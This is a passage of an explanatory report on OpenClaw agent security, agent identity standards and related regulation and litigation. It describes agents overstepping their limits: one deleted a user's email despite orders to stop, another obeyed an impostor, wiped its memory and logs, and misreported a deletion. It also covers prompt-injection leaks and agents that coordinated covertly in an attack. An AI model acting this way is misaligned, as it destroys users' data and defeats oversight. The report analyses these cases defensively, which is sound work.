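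2. It checks the sender. By default a stranger gets a pairing code that expires after an hour, and the Gateway ignores the stranger's messages until the owner approves the code.
3. It uses a label called a session key to choose the conversation that the message belongs to.
4. It sends the model the message, the earlier conversation and several text files of standing instructions.
5. The model replies with a tool call, such as a command that searches the reports folder. The Gateway checks whether its settings allow that tool, then runs the command.
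6. The output goes back to the model, which calls more tools until it has sent the email.
7. The Gateway posts a reply in WhatsApp and saves a transcript on the laptop.

The fourth step usually sends data off the laptop. According to *Case Study* (2026) by IMDA, Singapore's media and technology regulator, most users connect OpenClaw to an outside company's model, so the contents of files and emails may go to that company without the user realising.

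The Gateway has much better information than an office firewall because it handles the sender's identity, the request and each tool call, but it enforces only the limits the owner has set.

### What OpenClaw treats as a boundary

Under OpenClaw's *Security trust model*, each Gateway supports one trust boundary, meaning a single operator or a team whose members trust each other. Anyone who can message an agent that has tools shares its authority. If the owner lets her business partner message the assistant, a setting can keep his conversation separate from hers, but he can still ask it to read her files and send mail from her account. People who don't trust each other need separate Gateways, preferably on separate machines.

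The session key is, in the developers' words, "a routing selector, not an authorization token". A program that supplies the key to the owner's conversation has not proved that it acts for her. Separate conversations also became less private during 2026. In May, OpenClaw's security guide described a default that limited an agent's session tools to its current conversation and any it had started. By September, an agent outside a sandbox (an isolated environment for running commands) could by default read every conversation on the Gateway and send messages into it.

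OpenClaw's approvals are off by default, so it runs commands without asking the owner. When the owner turns them on, each approval covers one exact command and, where possible, the one local file the command runs. OpenClaw refuses the command if it can't identify that file. The developers still describe approvals as guardrails for the operator's intent, because OpenClaw can't work out everything a script might load or do. For a strong boundary they recommend sandboxing, which is also off by default.

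They also advise users to assume that an attacker can manipulate the model. A report of prompt injection therefore doesn't count as a vulnerability unless the attack also gets past a login, a policy or a sandbox. If a supplier's invoice tricked the owner's assistant into emailing a bank statement, OpenClaw would have worked as designed as long as the assistant's settings allowed it to read the statement and send mail. This position is consistent, but it leaves the owner responsible for limits that a company's security department would normally set.

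Route-based control has a similar weakness on a private machine. In August 2026 OpenClaw's developers added an optional list of permitted destinations for commands that run on the Gateway's machine. OpenClaw acknowledges in its comparison with a rival agent that the list covers only cooperating traffic. A command outside a sandbox can open its own connection and bypass the proxy that checks the list, unless the owner has also set up a rule in the operating system.

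### The inbox incident of February 2026

Summer Yue, the Meta alignment researcher whose agents deleted her email, had used OpenClaw on a small test inbox for weeks before she connected her real one. Willison (2026), a software developer and blogger, reproduces her account. She asked the agent to check the real inbox too and suggest what to archive or delete, and added "don't action until I tell you to". The real inbox was so large that OpenClaw had to compress the conversation, and she said her instruction to wait was lost in the process.

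The agent then began clearing the inbox by running commands on Yue's Mac mini. A comment in one command described a "nuclear option" of trashing everything older than 15 February that wasn't on a list to keep. At 6:00 pm Yue asked from her phone what was going on. Over the next three minutes she wrote "Do not do that", "Stop don't do anything" and "STOP OPENCLAW", but the agent continued. She ran to the Mac mini and killed the processes. By then the agent had deleted or archived more than 200 emails, according to TechRadar.

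The stop messages probably failed because of their wording. OpenClaw's *fix(auto-reply): expand standalone stop phrases*, a change to the software's code and documentation, shows that the earlier version recognised "/stop" and six words: stop, esc, abort, wait, exit and interrupt. Each halted the agent directly, but only if it was the whole message. Yue's longer messages presumably went to the model as ordinary text, so a plain "stop" might have saved much of her inbox. The code change added all three of her phrases. According to the release notes for version 2026.2.24 (OpenClaw, 2026), a stop phrase must still be the entire message, so "please stop deleting my email" would presumably still fail.

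The reason the agent started deleting is less certain. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* quotes Yue as saying that she had removed every "be proactive" instruction she could find from the agent's files, but might have missed one. Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) explain in *Agents of Chaos* that OpenClaw has a safeguard against forgetting. Before compacting a conversation, it prompts the agent to save important information to a file. But this works only if the model recognises that an instruction is important.

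When Yue asked later, the agent said it remembered her instruction and had violated it. This is weak evidence that the instruction was still in its working memory during the deletions, because the agent could have recovered the text afterwards from a transcript or from her complaint. The agent apologised and saved a rule to get explicit approval before acting, but that rule, like her instruction, is only text, and it is stored in a file the agent can edit.

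A permission outside the prompt would not have depended on the model's memory. If Yue had turned on approvals, the first command to trash her mail would have waited for her answer. But another comment in the agent's commands was about looping until everything old was gone, and a user who approves a script with such a loop approves every deletion it makes.

A read-only mail token would have been safer, because the mail provider enforces it. The agent could still have searched the inbox and suggested what to delete, which was all Yue wanted at that stage. Deleting the messages she approved would have required a token that permits changes. Gmail can't limit such a token to particular messages, so she could have given it to a small separate program that accepts only the messages on her approved list. She would also have had to store the token where the agent couldn't read it. IMDA warns that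 OpenClaw can read any file its user can, including stored tokens, unless the user turns on sandboxing.

IMDA recommends that users enforce approvals through the system where possible, because an agent may bypass or "forget" a prompt. It also recommends testing these approvals in long, multi-step tasks. Yue's weeks of successful testing gave her false confidence because the small inbox she tested on had never triggered compaction.

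A read-only permission doesn't help with tasks that require changes. The Wire China reports that Luo, a consultant in Shanghai, asked an agent to organise his files into two folders, and it permanently erased dozens of documents, including reports for clients. He was using QClaw, a Tencent tool that lets people send commands to OpenClaw through WeChat. Ordinary file permissions would not have prevented this, since on most computers a program that can move a file out of a folder can also delete it. Luo needed a tool that could only move files, or at least a backup that the agent couldn't reach.

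### Agents that answer to more than one person

Yue and Luo were instructing their own agents, while Shapira and colleagues studied what happens when other people can talk to an agent too. They ran six OpenClaw agents for two weeks, each on its own virtual machine with an email account, persistent memory and unrestricted use of the command line. Four used the Chinese model Kimi K2.5 and two used Claude Opus 4.6. The agents talked to their owners and other people on Discord, a group-chat service, and twenty AI researchers tried to make them misbehave. The researchers were looking for possible failures, so their results don't show how often they happen.

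The agents obeyed most requests from people who weren't their owners, as long as the requests didn't look harmful. They listed, created and transferred files for strangers who gave no clear reason. One researcher told an agent called Ash that he urgently needed some information and got a list of 124 emails, most of which had nothing to do with him. When he asked for the text as well, Ash sent him nine emails unrelated to him. Another agent, Jarvis, refused to give out a social security number from an email. When a researcher asked for the whole email instead, Jarvis disclosed it, including the number and bank details.

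A researcher impersonated Ash's owner, Chris, by changing his own Discord display name to "Chris". In the channel where he had already been talking to Ash, it noticed that his permanent user ID had not changed and refused his requests. He then opened a private channel under the same name. Ash had no record there of the earlier conversation and accepted him as its owner. On his instructions, it deleted the files that held its memory and settings and gave him administrative access.

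Shapira and colleagues suggest putting the owner's permanent ID in the agent's instructions. It would be more reliable for the Gateway to check the ID before it runs a command, because a manipulated model couldn't skip the check. OpenClaw already does this for two tools. According to its May guide, only the owner can use the job scheduler or the tool that changes the Gateway's settings. But anyone allowed to message the agent can ask it to run commands, unless the owner restricts this.

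Checking a sender's ID doesn't protect an agent that takes its rules from a document someone else can change. One researcher persuaded the agent Ash to help write a "constitution" for the Discord server and save a link to the document in its memory. The researcher later added rules to the document, including a list of banned members. When asked to enforce the bans, Ash removed people from the server. Ash's authorisation should have specified who could change its rules, as well as who could give it orders.

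The agents also resisted some attacks. One refused more than 14 attempts to gain special access with fake administrator tags, and another refused to alter stored emails directly even though it could reach them. A researcher asked two agents, Doug and Mira, to move the same file. Mira did it, but Doug refused and warned Mira that the researcher was making similar requests to both. Mira agreed to be more careful. Both agents used the same model, so the model alone doesn't explain their different responses.

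This experiment broke OpenClaw's own rules by letting people who didn't trust each other share agents with powerful tools. Its developers would probably treat much of what happened as expected behaviour. The results still matter for ordinary users, because adding an assistant to a group chat can create the same situation. IMDA found that once a user connects OpenClaw to a shared channel, such as one in Slack, it may accept instructions from anyone there. OpenClaw's *Security* describes somewhat stricter defaults: the agent works only in approved groups and usually responds only when someone mentions it. In a group the owner has allowed, though, other members may still be able to use her agent's authority.

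### Counts of exposed installations

Strangers can bypass chat apps if they can connect directly to the Gateway. Xiamen University Tan Kah Kee College's *OpenClaw安全性风险全链路分析及提示* cites the security company SecurityScorecard, which counted more than 135,000 installations detectable from the public internet in February 2026. Shanghai Jian Qiao University's *关于OpenClaw智能体软件的安全使用提示* puts the figure at over 340,000 but attributes it only to public security monitoring data. It explains that older versions of the Gateway listened for connections from any network by default.

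The two counts may have used different methods, so the difference between them doesn't show that exposure more than doubled. An exposed installation may also still require a password or token. The University of Chinese Academy of Sciences' *关于OpenClaw等开源AI智能体网络安全风险排查* warns that authentication was off by default, whereas OpenClaw's guide from May says that the Gateway refuses connections unless the user has configured authentication. The two documents may describe different versions of OpenClaw.

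Neither count includes agents that are reachable only from their own machine, which is now the default for ordinary installations. Such an agent can still delete its owner's inbox or follow a hidden instruction in an email. Scans help find agents that are exposed to attackers, but they don't show what an agent is authorised to do.

### China's restrictions and advice

Chinese authorities responded to OpenClaw in March 2026, when it was spreading rapidly in the country under the nickname "lobster". On 10 March the national cyber emergency centre warned that OpenClaw's default security settings were weak, according to TechNode's *China cyber emergency center flags security risks in AI agent OpenClaw* (2026). State-owned companies, banks and government agencies also received notices about using it at work. According to a Bloomberg report in The Straits Times, *China moves to curb use of OpenClaw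 AI at banks, state agencies*, some employees could not install it on office computers, or on personal phones that used their employer's network. Other notices allowed it with prior approval, and some told organisations to report existing installations for security checks.

The government restricted the technology without trying to stop it altogether. Tom's Hardware's *China bans OpenClaw from government computers and issues security guidelines* notes that a Shenzhen district was simultaneously proposing subsidies of up to 2 million yuan (about $289,000) for OpenClaw applications.

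The industry ministry's vulnerability database published "six dos and six don'ts" on 11 March, as Caixin's *Tech Brief (March 12)* (2026) reported. According to the full text in Huanqiu's *工信部:使用“龙虾”“六要六不要”!* (2026), users should give the agent only the permissions its task needs and not run it from an administrator account. They should require a second confirmation or human approval before the agent deletes files, sends data or changes system settings. They should also keep the Gateway off the public internet, be careful with downloaded add-ons and never turn off detailed logging.

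The advice treats personal assistants connected to chat apps as a separate risk. If such an agent has excessive permissions, someone who misuses it could read, change or delete any file. The ministry recommends restricting the agent to necessary folders, connecting through an encrypted channel, and either forbidding dangerous commands or requiring a second confirmation. Encryption protects a message on its way to the Gateway, but it wouldn't have stopped Ash from obeying the person posing as Chris.

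Further guidelines on 22 March told individuals to install OpenClaw only on a dedicated device or in an isolated environment, not on their everyday work computer. They also advised against storing or processing sensitive personal data there (Cui, 2026, *Guidelines released to curb OpenClaw security risks*). Following this advice would greatly reduce the harm from a mistake but rule out many of the tasks people want a personal assistant for, such as work on the owner's quarterly report. IMDA acknowledges this trade-off and says users should accept such risks deliberately, not because they overlooked a default setting.

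On 8 May three Chinese agencies issued broader guidelines for AI agents that stressed safety and controllability, according to Xinhua's *China accelerates AI agent governance amid emerging security risks*. China's later work on agent identities addressed how to trace an agent to whoever is responsible for it.

The March measures act at different points, and an outsider could check only some of them on a private machine:

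| Measure | Where it acts | Who could check it |
|---|---|---|
| No OpenClaw on office computers | Device | The employer, on its own computers |
| No OpenClaw on phones using the office network | Device and route | The employer, but only while the phone is on its network |
| No Gateway open to the internet | Route | Anyone who scans for it |
| Only necessary folders, no administrator account | Source | The owner, or someone with access to the machine |
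| A second confirmation before deleting or sending | Source | The owner, by testing it |
| Detailed logs left on | Record of what happened | The owner, or someone with access to the logs |

Outsiders cannot check most of the measures that would have helped Yue. Minimum permissions and a second confirmation limit what the agent may do on any network, but the settings are on her computer and she can change them. A scan would not flag a private installation that had full access to her mail. The mail provider is an exception, because it knows which scopes it has granted and can refuse a deletion if the agent's token is read-only. It has no such control over files on her laptop.

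An owner can follow the advice on logging and still lose records. OpenClaw saves transcripts on the user's disk, but IMDA notes that the Gateway's logs go by default to a temporary folder that the computer clears at every restart. IMDA recommends moving them to a permanent folder and having a separate system, which the agent cannot change, control logging. Ash's behaviour shows why this matters. A researcher who objected to being named in a document Ash had published told it to delete everything.

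Ash removed names, email addresses and descriptions of research from its memory file and from OpenClaw's daily logs, which are meant to be append-only. In another case, Ash reported deleting a confidential email, but its owner found the message still in the mailbox on the mail provider's website.

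## Registered identities for agents, 2026

Ash obeyed an impostor because it relied on a display name. Services that receive requests from agents have a similar problem, since an agent can log in with its user's password or give a name that anyone could copy. During 2026, standards groups and several governments worked on agent identities that services can verify, though they did not all define "agent" the same way.

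### What an agent's identity refers to

Suppose Dana, the accountant, now asks her clients to upload documents to a portal. The owner's assistant creates a sub-agent, a second agent that handles part of a task, to deliver the quarterly report. After uploading the file, the sub-agent follows a hidden instruction on a web page to download last year's tax return and post it to an outside address. It shuts down two minutes after the upload. The portal operator's options for preventing a repeat depend on what the sub-agent's identity refers to.

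| Identity refers to | In this case | What a block would stop |
|---|---|---|
| The model | The language model behind the assistant | Every product built on that model |
| The software product | OpenClaw | Every user's copy of OpenClaw |
| One running copy | The two-minute sub-agent | Nothing, because it has already shut down |
| The accountable owner | The owner of the firm | All her agents, and perhaps her own log-ins |

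An identity for the running copy is still useful. The portal can use it to cut off the sub-agent while leaving the assistant connected, and an investigator can later use it to separate the sub-agent's actions from the assistant's. But the portal needs the owner's identity to know whom to contact, so a service may need both identities and a reliable link between them.

Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026), in *AI Identity*, add the configured agent, meaning a model together with its standing instructions, personality file and tools. They think most identity problems arise here, because the instructions, file and tools can all change while the model stays the same. For example, after Ash deleted its memory and settings for the impostor, it had the same model, software and account name, but in practice it was a different agent. A service could detect such a change from a hash of the configuration,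 but the hash would also change whenever the owner edited an instruction.

Many organisations don't yet identify agents at any level. Otsuka and colleagues cite figures showing that only 21.9% treat agents as having their own identities, and 45.6% run them on shared API keys, which are fixed passwords for software.

### How a running program gets a credential

A workload identity is a credential for a running piece of software. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026), an individual IETF draft from July, treats an AI agent as a workload and applies existing standards to it. It relies mainly on SPIFFE, a framework that gives each program a name such as `spiffe://firm.example/report-uploader`.

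A program normally needs a secret to prove who it is, and somebody has to give it that secret safely. SPIRE, a widely used implementation of SPIFFE, avoids this by checking the program from outside. If the sub-agent ran on a company's servers, the process would go roughly like this:

1. An administrator writes a rule that a program in a certain container, under a certain system account, may have the name "report-uploader".
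2. A helper program on each machine proves to a central server which machine it is on, for example with a document signed by the cloud provider.
3. The sub-agent starts and asks the helper for an identity. It presents no password.
4. The helper asks the operating system which process made the request, and looks up its account and container.
5. If these match the rule, the sub-agent receives a private key and a certificate that binds the matching public key to its name.
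6. The certificate expires soon, often within an hour. The helper renews it for as long as the process still matches.

NIST's *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 post based on comments from industry, notes that people often leave API keys and tokens unprotected in settings files and logs. SPIFFE removes this weakness because nobody has to copy a long-lived secret into a file. Kasselman and colleagues also require that the language model never has access to the credentials, which are held by the ordinary software around it, so that a hidden instruction can't make the model reveal them.

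The sub-agent then has to prove to the portal that it holds the private key. With mutual TLS, each side presents a certificate and signs part of the exchange that opens an encrypted connection. This proves who is at the other end of the connection, which may not be the sub-agent. If a company's decrypting proxy ends the connection and opens another, the portal receives the proxy's certificate, so the identity presented to the portal depends on the route.

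The IETF's group on Workload Identity in Multi-System Environments (WIMSE) is therefore developing ways to put the proof in the message. The sub-agent sends an identity token, which binds its name to a public key, together with a short proof that it signs for this request:

```
{
  "aud": "https://portal.ledger.example/upload",
  "exp": 1796405460,
  "jti": "k29x...",
  "wth": "7c1e..."
}
```

The "aud" and "exp" fields work as they do in the on-behalf-of token, and "jti" is a unique number. "wth" holds a hash of the identity token, so nobody can attach the proof to another program's identity. The proof can also include a hash of a token that carries authority, to tie the program's identity to a particular permission.

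WIMSE's other method signs the web request, including its HTTP method, path, identity token and a hash of its contents. If anything on the route swaps the attached report for another file, the signature check fails. Both methods work through a proxy, but they aren't tied to one connection, so someone who copies a message could send it again. To prevent this, Kasselman and colleagues rely on short lifetimes and unique numbers, which the portal has to check.

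### Web Bot Auth

A company can use SPIFFE internally because all its services trust the same issuer. Dana's portal has no reason to trust an issuer it has never heard of. Web Bot Auth, a scheme under development at the IETF, relies on web domains instead. The operator of an agent publishes its public keys at a standard address on its own domain, and the agent adds headers like these to each request:

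```
Signature-Agent: "https://assistant.example"
Signature-Input: sig1=("@authority" "signature-agent");
   created=1796405400;expires=1796405460;
   keyid="p4Rz...";tag="web-bot-auth"
Signature: sig1=:mT0v...:
```

The website fetches the keys from assistant.example and checks the signature. Until now, sites have mostly recognised automated visitors by a name in the request, which anyone can copy, or by lists of network addresses, which go out of date. A signature still works when the operator moves to a different network.

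In the minimal form above, the signature covers only the website's domain and the operator's domain. It doesn't cover the page or the contents of the request, so an agent that makes purchases or uploads files would need to sign more of the request. The signature usually identifies the company that runs the agent rather than the customer using it, and a service with a million customers may sign all their requests with the same key.

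| Mechanism | What a valid check proves | What it leaves unproved |
|---|---|---|
| SPIFFE certificate with mutual TLS | A program that met the issuer's conditions holds the key at the other end of this connection | Who is behind a proxy, who gave the task |
| WIMSE proof or signed request | The named program's key signed for this destination, or this exact request | Whether the user authorised it |
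| Web Bot Auth | The holder of the domain's key recently signed a request to this site | Which user or running copy is involved, whether the operator is honest |

The sub-agent that leaked the tax return could pass all three checks. It was the right program with the right key, but it had followed a bad instruction. As Otsuka and colleagues write, workload identity "authenticates the container and not the content". Authority has to come from something else, such as an on-behalf-of token.

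They go further and argue that identity for agents needs designing from first principles, because agents can be copied, often have no lasting memory and may give different outputs for the same input. This argument is convincing against passwords and biometrics, which assume a human body. It is weaker against workload identity, which was never meant for humans, and their own review rates SPIFFE and WIMSE as ready for use in authentication. The missing piece is mostly a way to verify authority across several hand-overs. The Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026) reports that companies answering a separate NIST request on agent security agreed that NIST's existing digital identity guidelines are the right foundation but incomplete for agents.

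A personal laptop is a harder case for SPIFFE, because the owner is also the administrator. She writes the rule and can change the software that checks it. Her assistant runs under her account, as do her browser and any malicious program she has installed by mistake, so the account doesn't distinguish them. A hash of the program file wouldn't help much either, since OpenClaw runs on Node.js, which also runs a lot of other software. The security chip in her laptop could protect the assistant's key from theft, but it wouldn't prove that the assistant is still following her instructions.

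NIST considers consumer agents the greater challenge because businesses have little control over their identities. The FIDO Alliance, which develops passkeys, is looking at agent credentials that would be tied to users' identities, but NIST describes the work as early. NIST also expects people to keep sharing passwords unless the secure method is easier.

### China's identity codes

China has gone furthest towards a register of agents. Its May 2026 guidelines, which Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents* translates in full, call for work on registration platforms that would manage agents' digital identities and list their capabilities. The platforms would also support queries about an agent's developer, deployment and certificates.

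The guidelines connect identity to authority only in general terms. They distinguish decisions only the user may make, those that need the user's authorisation, and those an agent may make alone. The user must keep the final say, and the agent must not exceed what the user authorised. In sensitive sectors, regulators can require filing, testing and product recalls. Office and entertainment agents, which would presumably include the owner's assistant, are subject mostly to self-assessment and platform rules.

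GB/Z 185-2026, a standard released in June, sets out a procedure for registering agents' identities. The industry ministry (MIIT) explains in *AI Enters the “Era of Collaboration”!* (2026) that a registration provider verifies an agent, opens an account for it, allocates an identity code and issues credentials, which the provider can later suspend, reactivate or revoke. Each code belongs to exactly one agent, and two agents must authenticate each other before any interaction.

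The ministry's explanation doesn't settle whether "one agent" means a product, a configured assistant or a running copy. If the sub-agent in the tax return case needed its own code, the provider would have to verify and register a program that exists for two minutes. If it shared the assistant's code, other agents couldn't tell the two apart, and suspending the code would stop both. The procedure seems best suited to agents that companies offer to the public over a long period. Its advantage over a block by one portal is that a suspended code should stop working with every agent that checks it.

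Nobody has to use the codes yet, because "GB/Z" marks a guidance document. According to SESEC's *China will Accelerate Agentic AI Standardization*, the national standards administration plans to make the identity code standards mandatory once pilot users have tested them. SESEC, which follows Chinese standards for European industry, warns that every agent operating in China may then need a code. In Ma's report for Science and Technology Daily, *《人工智能 智能体互联》系列8项国家标准正式发布*, the software company Inspur names Huawei, Tsinghua University and China Telecom among the 27 organisations approved as early pilot users in December 2025.

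Even if codes were mandatory, someone would still have to refuse agents that lacked them. The 2024 proposals for agent IDs had already noted that an agent without an ID might use a website as a human would. For example, an OpenClaw user who never registered her assistant could have it shop online through her own browser, and the shop would have no code to check.

### NIST's project and the work on public services

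In their February concept paper, Booth and colleagues at NIST's cybersecurity centre asked whether the information that identifies an agent should be fixed or last only as long as a task, and whether an identity should be tied to particular hardware, software or an organisation. Besides SPIFFE and OAuth, they considered SCIM, a standard for creating and removing accounts across many systems. SCIM could also remove an agent's identity when a company retires the agent.

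Biometric Update reports that most of the roughly 650 responses came with dozens of pages of attachments. The centre has since published a summary on the project's online hub, and NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* invites further comments on a rolling basis. ("SI" stands for "super intelligence", the term that a September 2026 executive order requires US agencies to use for AI.) In September, NIST (2026) finalised guidelines on protecting access tokens from misuse.

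In October the project published ten principles in *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026). Each agent should have its own identity, distinct from the people and systems it works for and traceable to whoever launched it, according to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*. Its access should be minimal, temporary and revocable, and what it is allowed to do should be kept separate from what it decides to try. Identity is one part of a larger design. To stop a confused deputy, for instance, NIST combines delegation, least privilege, separate policies and access decisions that are always the same for the same facts. NIST acknowledges that current standards and technology don't fully meet every principle. The project is due to end with a practice guide based on working demonstrations.

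Estonia has also moved to give agents digital identities that link them to a human, according to Biometric Update's *Identity emerges as governance layer for agentic AI*. Estonians already sign documents with state-issued digital IDs, which gives the country a good starting point for identifying the accountable person. Dana's portal could use such a link to find out whom to contact about the stolen tax return, but not to check whether that person had allowed the agent to download it.

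The World Bank's November rating of existing digital ID systems makes the same distinction. If the owner has her assistant file the firm's tax return with a government service, a national ID system can authenticate her when she approves the filing, but there is not yet a way to check that the filing is within the assistant's authority. Administrative records are often the only proof that she may represent the firm.

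Some governments already have agents in service. Abu Dhabi's renews disability cards and trade licences before they expire, and Ukraine's lets people request income certificates in a chat, Biometric Update reports. Marie Eichholtzer, the World Bank specialist who presented the rating, wants every grant for such work to record:

- who the principal is, who made the grant and who will act
- which acts it permits, with their limits
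- whether the actor can act alone or only jointly with someone else
- whether it is still valid, and whether the actor can delegate it further

She advises governments never to let an agent use a citizen's login. Services should accept only agents they can verify and keep a register of trusted ones. A service could check a grant by holding the record itself, querying an official source or accepting a signed credential. The credential works without a connection, but as with other offline tokens, the service may not learn that someone has withdrawn the grant.

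The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN's telecoms agency, launched a group on trust and identity for humans and agents in July, with the backing of 54 governments. The group can't issue binding standards, but it prepares reports and specifications for bodies that can. It next meets in January and May 2027. Debora Comparin, who co-chairs it, wants to avoid repeating the fragmentation of human digital ID, which still works poorly across borders. China's standard, which has its own codes and protocol, may already make fragmentation harder to avoid.

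William Zhang of the World Bank cautioned that knowing who the agents are doesn't make them safe. He and an ITU colleague cited a July incident in which OpenAI agents, during internal security evaluations, broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Investigators found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had coordinated through an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. Separate identities might have helped investigators determine which agents took part, but a certificate for each agent would not have stopped them from cooperating.

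### A rule that depended on nationality

Some rules can't work without reliable identification. In June 2026 a US directive on foreign users of two Anthropic models reportedly led to an 18-day shutdown for everyone. Such a rule requires a company to know which of its users are foreign, and an ordinary account doesn't contain that information. An email address doesn't show nationality, a payment card may belong to an employer, and a network address shows at most where a connection comes out, which a traveller or relay user can change.

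Agents make the check even harder. A software company may use one API key to serve thousands of its own customers, some of them through agents that run unattended. The model provider can identify the company but not the person behind each request. The credentials described above would not have filled this gap, because SPIFFE identifies a program and Web Bot Auth identifies an operator. A provider that must exclude a group it cannot recognise can be sure of complying only if it excludes everyone.

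If applied generally, the obvious remedy of making every user prove who they are and having agents pass that proof along would create the system of linked identities that Flanagan warns about.

### What identifiers reveal, and ways to reveal less

In Flanagan's view, people want to identify agents for several reasons, each calling for different information. Someone has to bear the loss when an agent overspends. Services want to keep out malicious requests and give legitimate agents a more efficient way to do business. Some motives are commercial, because an agent that finds the right product and buys it never sees an advertisement or upgrade offer. Some of these purposes may not require identifying the agent.

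Her main concern is still that a shared identifier lets services combine their data about a person. Someone might use an agent to look for affordable housing, manage an illness and find a new contract without telling current clients, and a data broker could link these activities. Browsing history already allows some of this.

Personal agents' identities are especially likely to reveal their owners. When a large company signs its agents' requests with one shared key, the signature doesn't show which customer an agent is acting for, but if someone runs her own assistant and signs with a key on her own domain, the key identifies her to every site she uses. A permanent Chinese identity code for a personal assistant would also identify its owner to any service that could see it. Other agents could probably see the code, since agents would authenticate each other before every interaction.

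The simplest protection is to give each service a different identifier for the owner. The owner's login provider could give Dana's portal one number for her and an airline another, and only the provider could match them. OpenID Connect already supports this for human users. Kasselman and colleagues recommend short-lived tokens that work at one service and, where possible, tokens whose contents the service can't read. The service sends such a token to the authorisation server and receives only the facts it needs. However, the server's operator then learns which services the owner uses and when, so some of the private information moves to another company. Their draft also requires audit logs to record the agent's identifier and the user it acts for, which limits how much privacy the tokens can provide.

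Blind signatures can keep the issuer from making the match as well. Privacy Pass, an IETF standard from 2024, includes a version of this method. Leaving out some padding and hashing, it works as follows. The issuer has a public key (e, N) and a secret number d. The owner's software chooses a random token m and a random number r, and sends the issuer

m′ = m · rᵉ mod N

The issuer checks whatever it needs to know about her, such as her nationality, and signs m′ without being able to recover m:

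s′ = (m′)ᵈ = mᵈ · r mod N

Her software divides by r to get s = mᵈ mod N, and her agent later presents m and s to a service. The service checks that sᵉ = m mod N. It learns that the issuer approved somebody. Even if the service shows m to the issuer, the issuer has no record that connects m to her.

A blind token could in principle have satisfied a nationality rule without giving Anthropic anyone's name. But a government or company would first have had to verify a very large number of people, and users could pass their tokens to others. The service can accept each token only once, which limits sharing but doesn't prevent it. Anonymity also makes it harder to exclude an agent that misbehaves. If the sub-agent had used a blind token to enter Dana's portal, the portal could not have banned its owner or told her about the leak. Dana has to know whose accounts she is handling anyway, so anonymity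 offers little there. Anonymity makes more sense for an agent that only compares flights or reads public pages.

SpruceID, which sells digital credentials, asked NIST to compare OAuth delegation with credentials that carry permissions and let the holder disclose only selected facts. The comparison would be useful, but removing the user's name won't protect her if the permissions reveal too much about her, as they could in Flanagan's example of a flight to a job interview. Software on the traveller's laptop could check the sensitive conditions and send the airline only the flight number and a spending limit. The airline could then enforce only the spending limit, and she would have to trust her own agent to follow the other conditions.

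## Disputes over whose permission counts, late 2025 to autumn 2026

A website that can identify an AI agent can also refuse to admit it, even when a customer has logged the agent in and told it what to buy. The disputes are over actions that the customer has authorised but the service does not permit. Access tokens mostly avoid this problem because the service decides what permissions a token can grant and which programs may request one, so a valid token implies the service's consent. An agent that works through a browser with the customer's own login has only the customer's consent.

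### Amazon's suit against Perplexity

Perplexity, an AI search company, makes a browser called Comet with an optional shopping agent, the Assistant. Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) describes how it works. If a user asks for a scanner on Amazon:

1. Comet, running on her computer, loads the Amazon page.
2. The Assistant takes a screenshot and sends it to Perplexity's servers.
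3. The servers send back an instruction, such as which button to click.
4. The Assistant carries out the instruction in the browser, which sends the resulting request to Amazon.

On this description, Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon's.

Before Comet's release, Amazon told Perplexity that its AI products could not use Amazon's store. According to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026), Perplexity declined to send a user-agent string (the text that identifies a browser in each request) that would have let Amazon recognise and block the Assistant. PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace* reports that Amazon's complaint alleges that Amazon put up a technical barrier on 19 August 2025 and that within 24 hours Perplexity released a version to evade it. Amazon contacted Perplexity's chief executive twice in September and sued in November.

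The suit relied on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the US anti-hacking law of 1986, and a similar California statute. Under the CFAA, Amazon had to show that Perplexity intentionally accessed a protected computer without authorisation or beyond what was authorised, that it obtained information by doing so, and that it caused at least $5,000 of loss within a year.

Both companies accepted that customers had agreed to let the Assistant into their accounts. Amazon argued that this wasn't enough, and that Perplexity's servers were active participants because they directed the Assistant inside password-protected accounts. Perplexity replied that "the only relevant access to Amazon's servers was by users of the Comet browser" (quoted in SiliconANGLE, 2026), and that any intent to enter the checkout page was therefore the user's. Perplexity also accused Amazon of protecting its advertising,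 which agents don't look at.

On 9 March 2026 Judge Maxine Chesney granted Amazon a preliminary injunction against Perplexity, a temporary ban while the case continues. She thought the question was close but found strong evidence that Perplexity entered accounts "with the Amazon user's permission but without authorization by Amazon" (quoted in MediaPost's *Judge Bans Perplexity Shopping Agent From Amazon*). She therefore gave the site's refusal more weight than the customer's consent. The ban never took effect because the appeals court suspended it a week later, as Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026) reported.

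### What the appeals court decided

The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, overturned the injunction on 4 August. It concluded that the user had accessed Amazon's computers with the Assistant's help. Perplexity had received screenshots and sent instructions, but the court did not count this as entering Amazon's servers. The Assistant could not have violated the CFAA either, because the law applies to persons and the court called the Assistant "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes".

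The judges were also cautious because the CFAA is both a civil and a criminal law, and courts resolve ambiguities in criminal laws in the defendant's favour. If Perplexity's access was illegal, customers who used the Assistant might have committed a crime by helping.

This reasoning left the conflict over consent unresolved. The court decided that Perplexity had not done the accessing, so it did not need Amazon's permission under this particular law. The court did not say that a customer's permission overrides a store's refusal, and it added in a footnote that Amazon could still regulate access through its terms of service with customers. In *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, McCarthy (2026) welcomed the outcome but warned that Perplexity might still lose on other grounds. In comments below the post, the law professor Eric Goldman asked where the ruling leaves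 Perplexity's users, since Amazon might now bring claims against them.

The decision also depends on how the software is built. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) notes that the court distinguished Facebook v. Power Ventures, an earlier case in which the defendant's own systems had sent messages through Facebook. An agent company whose servers contact a website directly could still be liable.

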